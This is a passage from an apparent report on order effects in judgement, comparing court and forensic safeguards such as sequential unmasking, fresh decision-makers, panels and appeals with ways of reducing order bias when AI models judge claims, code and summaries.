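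If a file is too long for the model to process at once, the software could have it write notes instead of scores. A note such as "The tenant reported the leak on 3 March, page 41" records a fact without committing the model to an outcome. Such notes have not been tested as a way to reduce order effects, and the model could still favour one side by leaving out facts.

A model can become less sensitive to order without becoming more open-minded. Suttle and Lillis warn that a model can seem hard to persuade because it relies on its own analysis or because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. A test of any instruction should therefore also check that the verdict still responds when a strong argument replaces a weak one.

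### Keeping prejudicial material out

Courts can also control whether the decision-maker sees a piece of evidence at all. American federal judges can exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. In Germany, if a court departs from a negotiated agreement with a defendant, it can't use the confession the defendant made as part of it. But the judges have already heard the confession, so they have to decide as if they hadn't.

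People probably find it hard to disregard prejudicial material once they have seen it. In the German dice experiment, a number that most of the junior lawyers called irrelevant still affected the sentences they gave. A confession is much more informative than a dice throw, so it should be harder to disregard. This is a reason to keep prejudicial material out from the start rather than tell people to ignore it.

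A model has an advantage here because a new session has no trace of material the software leaves out. For example, hiding an earlier model's wrong labels made GPT-4.1 more accurate when it checked messages against a company's rules. But a correct earlier label may help, so a full test has to count the correct decisions lost by hiding labels as well as the errors avoided.

Telling a model to disregard information is less dependable than leaving it out. In the experiment on refund and warranty claims, warnings only partly reduced the influence of past outcomes on DeepSeek. Omitting the outcomes removes that influence entirely, although the facts of the past cases can still affect the verdict.

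Someone also has to decide what to remove. An earlier reviewer's note might read, "2 out of 5, because line 40 doesn't check the user's input." Removing the whole note loses the warning about a possible security flaw, but if only the score is removed, the earlier reviewer's opinion is still fairly clear. A second model could do the screening, but its mistakes would be hard to notice because the later reviewer never sees what it removed.

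Withholding material from the reviewer is different from withholding it from the parties. Suttle and Lillis cite a principle of administrative law that a decision should rest only on material that the parties could see and answer. An agency could hide a fraud score from a model while the model reads a claim, but the claimant should be able to challenge the score if it later affects the decision.

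### Recording findings before seeing the rest

Some information is useful to forensic examiners but could bias them if they see it too early. To limit this bias, Itiel Dror, Jeff Kukucka and colleagues advocate linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners receive information in stages and record what they find before moving on. As Stetson University describes it, a fingerprint examiner identifies the important features of the print from the crime scene before looking at the suspect's print. The examiner should also decide whether the prints match before learning that the suspect has confessed.

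Stetson University illustrates the reason with an ambiguous character that could be a B or a 13. People read it as a B if they have just read an A and as a 13 if they have just read 14. An examiner who starts with the suspect's print could similarly see its features in a smudged mark and overlook the differences.

The procedure has a clear rationale, but its limits follow from how it works:

- It delays the influence of the suspect's print without removing it. A record of the first findings can reveal that an examiner later changed them, but not whether the change was justified.
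- An examiner may notice a real feature only after seeing what to compare it with. A ban on all later changes would therefore cause errors of its own.
- Some evidence can't be separated from its context. A handwriting expert can't examine a threatening letter without seeing some of its words.
- It doesn't settle which side should go first at a trial, where neither the prosecution's nor the defence's evidence is the neutral starting point.

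A code review could use the same stages. The model would first see the requirements and the code, without the author's explanation or any earlier scores, and list possible flaws with line numbers. The software would save this list, then show the model the remaining material and ask it to explain whether each finding still stands. In a benefits review, the model would compare the application with the legal criteria before seeing a previous official's decision.

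Courts don't always follow this sequence. When a German court rehears the facts of a case on appeal, it normally reads out the relevant parts of the first judgment before it questions the defendant and hears the evidence. The judges need to know what they are reviewing, but they also learn the earlier verdict before forming their own view.

Recording findings first could conflict with the advice to avoid interim verdicts, since some models tend to keep a first answer they can see, while others often abandon it when challenged. One proposal is to record a list of observations instead of a verdict. This may be safer because an observation such as "line 40 doesn't check the user's input" leaves open whether the flaw is serious enough to block the change. Another proposal is to have a new session make the final decision using the list, without seeing it as its own earlier answer.

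The closest test on models used pairs of news summaries. The model judges became more consistent when they analysed each summary alone before comparing the two and could also call a tie, but much of the gain came from ties. Timing also mattered for the radiologists, who relied less on the AI tool when they recorded their own diagnosis first.

A direct test would use cases with known answers and give each an earlier score, either right or wrong. One group of model runs would get the score at the start, another only after recording findings (sequential unmasking), and a third not at all. Sequential unmasking would be worth the extra step if it prevented most of the errors caused by wrong scores and kept most of the benefit of right ones. If the runs without the score did just as well, leaving it out would be simpler.

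## Legal rules on who decides and how decisions are checked

Rules on argument and evidence are meant to make a single hearing fair. Because a hearing can still go wrong, legal systems also bring in a new decision-maker, have several people decide, require reasons or let someone decide again. All of these safeguards are easy to copy with models, but a second model, or a second run of the same one, often makes the same mistake as the first.

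### A fresh decision-maker

A retrial normally goes to a new jury, so that no juror has an earlier verdict to defend. The equivalent for an AI model is to review each item in a new session. This excludes outside information more strictly than a court can, since a session contains only what the software puts in it, whereas a new juror may have read about the case. But every session uses the same model, so if it favours whatever comes last, it will do so each time.

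Temkit, who found that earlier verdicts in a conversation changed later ones, recommends a new session for each item wherever a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. This gives up prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse its processing of earlier text. Where that is too expensive, Temkit suggests mixing items likely to pass with items likely to fail. The evidence for mixing is poor. Three models judged 21 items in one conversation, and when the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. A judge who ignored the history would produce the same rise because the bad items came last, so the rise does not establish the drift that Temkit infers from it. Compared with verdicts from fresh sessions, the sorted order made no reliable difference overall, whereas the mixed order did.

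Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested using fresh sessions to review a model's work. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The last column combines the first two measures into one score.

| What the reviewer could see | Planted errors found | Reported errors that were real | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a new session | 27% | 32% | 28.6 |
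| The whole conversation that produced it | 28% | 26% | 27.1 |
| The work and the original instructions, in a new session | 22% | 27% | 23.8 |
| The whole conversation and a first review | 23% | 21% | 21.7 |

Reviews in a new session did clearly better than second reviews in the old session, but not reliably better than first reviews there. The case for a new session is therefore strongest when someone wants a second review. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the errors.

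### Panels that vote separately

Appeal courts often sit in panels of three or more. The classic argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which shows that a majority is more reliable than one person if each member is right more often than not and the members' errors are independent. Three such judges who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority decision about 90% of the time.

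Judging in groups may also weaken recency in people. Ahlawat and Fogarty (2003), in *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments*, asked experienced auditors whether a company was likely to survive. Recency affected individual auditors' judgments but had no important effect on group judgments. Kerr and Jung's mock juries, by contrast, still showed an order effect after deliberating. Group members could talk to one another in both experiments, so neither tests separate voting.

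Models mostly don't meet the theorem's requirement of independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8%. With independent errors, the panel would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of these shared errors may be defensible minority readings of contested items.

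A formula converts the correlation between members' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of members and r is the average correlation between their errors. For Kohli's nine models r is 0.39, which gives 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1 ÷ r, or about 2.6.

Better models can make more similar mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that when judging pairs of answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were together worth only 1.4 independent votes, while ten votes from five small open models, each judging with two different prompts, were worth about 3.75. The three leading models were still more accurate. Their majority verdict was correct on 93% of pairs, compared with 60% for the small models. A panel with few effective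 votes can therefore still be good, but its unanimous verdict adds little evidence to one member's verdict.

Panel members who share no other errors can still make the same error if they all read the material in the same order. Suppose each of three models denies a borderline claim 80% of the time when it reads the objections last and 20% of the time when it reads the claimant's case last. If all three read the objections last, the majority denies the claim about 90% of the time, by the same arithmetic that makes Condorcet's panel reliable. If all three read the claimant's case last, the majority denies it about 10% of the time. Majority voting therefore increases the order effect from 60 percentage points to 79.

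Giving the panel members different reading orders removes this shared cause. With four such models, two reading each order, the panel splits evenly about half the time, compared with 15% when all four read the same order. An even split is a visible reason to involve a person.

Statistics on how often members agree may not reveal the problem. Hossain and colleagues altered the correct answers in a set of comparisons so that the judges with the strongest position bias were often wrong together. With 20% of the answers altered, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. Yet verdicts with at least three quarters of the votes were right only 79% of the time, compared with 90% when they altered as many answers without regard to position bias. Favouring verdicts with more support from the other judges recovered two percentage points.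 The researchers created this failure on purpose, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are.

Letting models debate is riskier than letting them vote. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's verdicts on two answers conflicted when the answers' order was reversed. Panels of three different models had 2% to 13% fewer conflicts than their best member. Debates between agents built from one model mostly increased conflicts. On hard comparisons, conflicts rose from 39% to 65% of pairs for a small Qwen model, but fell from 65% to 52% for a larger one.

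Separate votes also need protection from later influence. *When Does Developing an Independent Estimate Reduce the Biasing Influence* reports an experiment in which auditors worked out their own figure for a company's accounts. Those who did so before hearing the figure management preferred were still susceptible to its influence, and those who did so afterwards were less so. The paper attributes this difference to recency. A panel that records first votes but lets members revise them after seeing the others' may lose much of the benefit of voting separately.

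### Written reasons

Judges usually have to explain their decisions, which lets the losing side see what to challenge and an appeal court see what to check. Many lawyers also hope that people decide more carefully when they know they will have to explain their decision.

*It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) tested two possible safeguards on 306 mock jurors. Some knew from the start that they would have to justify their decision to a group of lawyers, some had to play devil's advocate by listing the flaws in each item of evidence, some did both and some did neither. The jurors' ratings of the evidence drifted towards their own verdicts, which is the coherence shift described earlier, and neither instruction reliably reduced the drift. Among jurors who acquitted, those who had played devil's advocate ended with slightly more one-sided ratings than the rest, though this difference could easily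 be due to chance.

The test was mild. Jurors reported feeling little pressure to justify themselves, and all of them eventually wrote a justification, so the experiment compared jurors who expected to give reasons with jurors who didn't. A more specific task may work better. Carbone cites an experiment by Dan Simon in which the shifts fell by about half when people were asked, shortly before they decided, to consider that the other side might be right.

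Carbone also found that jurors who convicted misremembered how they had first rated the evidence. On a scale from −7 to 7, their ratings started at 0.5 on average and finished at 1.9, but they recalled their first ratings as 1.7. Even someone who sincerely explains a verdict afterwards will therefore tend to describe the evidence as it looked at the end, which limits what their reasons can reveal.

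A model's written reasons have a similar limit, since the explanations in the test with planted flaws looked sound in either order. In the Polish cases, asking models to be ready to justify a rating didn't reduce the order effect. Reasons are more useful when a reviewer has two sets, one from each order. If one explanation treats a missing payslip as decisive and the other treats it as a minor gap, the reviewer knows which rule to look up.

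Setting the standard in advance may do more to make verdicts consistent than explaining the result. Feng and colleagues had a model write one list of criteria per question and apply it to every pair of answers, which reduced conflicting verdicts by 16%. A court does something similar when it states the legal test before turning to the facts.

### Appeal and rehearing

An appeal court normally works from the record and the first judgment, and often accepts the first court's findings of fact. In a rehearing, the case is heard again from the start. Anyone setting up a second review of a model's verdict has to decide whether the reviewer should know the first result.

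Breast screening provides evidence on a larger scale than courts can. In England, two readers examine each woman's X-rays, and an arbitrator or a group settles their disagreements. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1.1 million women. For about two thirds of them, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Among women attending their first screening, when the first reader chose to recall a woman for more tests, the second did the same 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader chose not to recall her, visibility made no difference.

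Where the first reader's decision was hidden from the second reader, the programme recalled about two fewer women per 1,000 and found about as many cancers. Differences between screening centres explain some of this, since first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women where their decisions were hidden. But the pattern was similar within six centres that used both practices.

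*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* covers 83,265 sets of X-rays in Scotland, where second readers could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. The study found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. A caseworker who believes that the model is usually right may defer to it in the same way.

The English programme also ran a randomised trial of reversed order. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* explains that the second reader took each batch of women in the opposite order, so that the two readers would not be tired when reading the same women's mammograms. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that the change was not effective. This is a reason to doubt that reversing a queue makes up for fatigue, but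 the trial did not test reversing the order of evidence within a case.

### A second review in reversed order

For an AI model, the equivalent of a rehearing is a second run in a new session, with the evidence presented in reverse order. The decision stands if the two verdicts agree; otherwise, a person decides.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 claims and the model's flip rate is 15%, so 850 verdicts stand and 150 claims go to a person. Suppose also that 10% of the stable verdicts are wrong and that the person is right 80% of the time. The table compares this with running the model once, in a random order.

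| | One order, no person | Both orders, disagreements to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Claims a person reads | 0 | 150 |
| Wrong decisions among the 850 stable claims | 85 | 85 |
| Wrong decisions among the other 150 | 75 | 30 |
| Total wrong decisions | 160 | 115 |

The 75 is half of the 150 because each flipped verdict is wrong in one of the two orders. Together, the second run and 150 human decisions prevent 45 errors.

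The extra runs usually cost less than the human decisions. Feng and colleagues estimate that 19,500 comparisons cost less than $7 with an inexpensive model and would cost about $82,000 with human experts. Running a leading model on long case files costs far more per comparison, but the 150 human decisions take 25 hours at ten minutes a claim.

Some of the 150 claims would get different verdicts even without an order effect. If 5% of the model's verdicts change when it reads the same input twice, about 50 claims would go to a person by chance alone. Reviewing them is still useful, because a verdict that changes when the input hasn't is also doubtful.

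The human reviewer should read the file before seeing either verdict, for the reason the screening study gives. If every file puts the objections last, a reviewer prone to recency effects will decide all 150 claims with the same bias that the second run was meant to catch. To avoid this, half the files could put the objections first.

The procedure can't catch a verdict that is wrong in both orders. All 85 such errors stand, and nobody looks at them.

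The procedure also tests only two of the 720 possible orders for six items of evidence. Reversal is a weak choice of second order for detecting whether a model gives too little weight to the middle of a file, because it moves the first item to the end but the third only to fourth place. If the model has this flaw, it underweights the middle items both times, and the two verdicts agree.

Random orders also vary the middle, but testing only a few can easily miss an order effect. Suppose a claim would get a different verdict in 72 of its 720 possible orders, or 10%. Comparing two random orders would reveal this 18% of the time, three 27% of the time and ten 65% of the time. Many of the 720 orders may also make no sense, since a rebuttal has to follow the argument it answers. Shuffling whole issues while keeping each argument and its rebuttal together would avoid that.

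### Averaging, ties and less sensitive models

When the result is a score, averaging over several orders is an alternative to sending disagreements to a person. Xu and colleagues varied the order of the possible scores listed in a grading prompt. They compared averages over ten different orders with averages over ten runs in the same order, to separate the benefit of changing the order from the benefit of asking again. Changing the order improved agreement with human graders in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset and never reliably made it worse.

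Where averaging helped, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Random orders did about as well as a carefully balanced set. Three random orders are therefore a sensible default for scores, though they take three times as much computation as one. The separate scores are worth keeping because an average hides disagreement. A claim that scores 2 in one order and 8 in another averages 5, the same as one that scores 5 every time.

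Allowing ties is cheaper but produces fewer clear winners. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, AI judges that first analysed each summary in writing consistently chose the same winner in 37% to 73% of comparisons, but in at most 29% once they could also answer "Equal". With both written analysis and ties, the typical rate of disagreement was 43% on substance (which summary contained the more important information) and 4% on fluency. A benefits claim depends on substance, and an agency can't decide it with "Equal". The agency would have to treat a tie as a refusal, which puts the burden on the claimant, or send the claim to a person.

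A model that is not sensitive to order would be better. A designer could let the model process each side's evidence separately and give both sides the same position signals, so that neither comes first. This requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely give, and a model trained on ordered text may work less well this way. Anyone can use a cruder version by analysing each side in its own session, although the final comparison still has an order.

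Training models as judges can also make their verdicts more consistent. Feng and colleagues compared six models trained this way with the general models they came from. On hard comparisons, five of the six gave 21% to 35% fewer conflicting verdicts, and the sixth gave 10% more. The most consistent of the six still gave conflicting verdicts on 44% of pairs, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training as a judge. Choosing a better model may therefore help more than retraining a weak one.

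### The objection that consistency is not correctness

A model that denied every claim would pass every test in this section, because its verdicts would never change, a panel of its copies would always agree, and no claim would reach a person. An agency that rewarded consistency could end up with a model much like this one.

The objection is right about what agreement proves, but the tests are still useful because disagreement exposes errors. This also applies to sets of more than two verdicts. If a judge prefers bid A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of the three verdicts must be wrong. Feng and colleagues find the smallest number of changes that would make a set of verdicts coherent, and use it as a lower limit on the number of errors in the set.

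Among 13 models, the less consistent ones also made more errors on questions with known answers, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. This is weaker support than it looks, because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. It doesn't show that a consistent verdict from any one model is likely to be correct.

The practical reply is to check some stable verdicts too. In the example, a person could decide a random sample of 50 of the 850 claims on which the two orders agreed. If the person decided 5 of them differently, about 10% of the stable verdicts would probably be wrong. If the person decided none differently, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%, or about 50 claims. Even this small sample would quickly expose the model that denies everything.

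### What the record should contain

A court record lets someone who wasn't at the hearing find out what the judge saw. For a model's decision, the record should contain:

- the exact text the model received, in the order it received it, including instructions and any earlier items in the same session
- how the software chose that order, and what it left out or summarised
- the model's exact version and settings
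- every verdict, score and explanation as the model wrote it, including those from other orders and runs that nobody used
- what the person who decided saw, when they saw the model's verdict, and what they had concluded before that

The version matters because providers can change the model behind a name. In Temkit's study, the name "deepseek-chat" referred to DeepSeek V4 Flash in May 2026, and Temkit warns that the same names may later refer to a different model. If a record gives only the name, it could be impossible to repeat the decision.

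Keeping the original output is just as important. Song first reported that review in a fresh session worked better than a single review in the old session, then checked the records. In one run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The original output no longer existed, so Song could not check whether the model had produced them. After Song excluded that run, the fresh session's advantage was no longer statistically significant.
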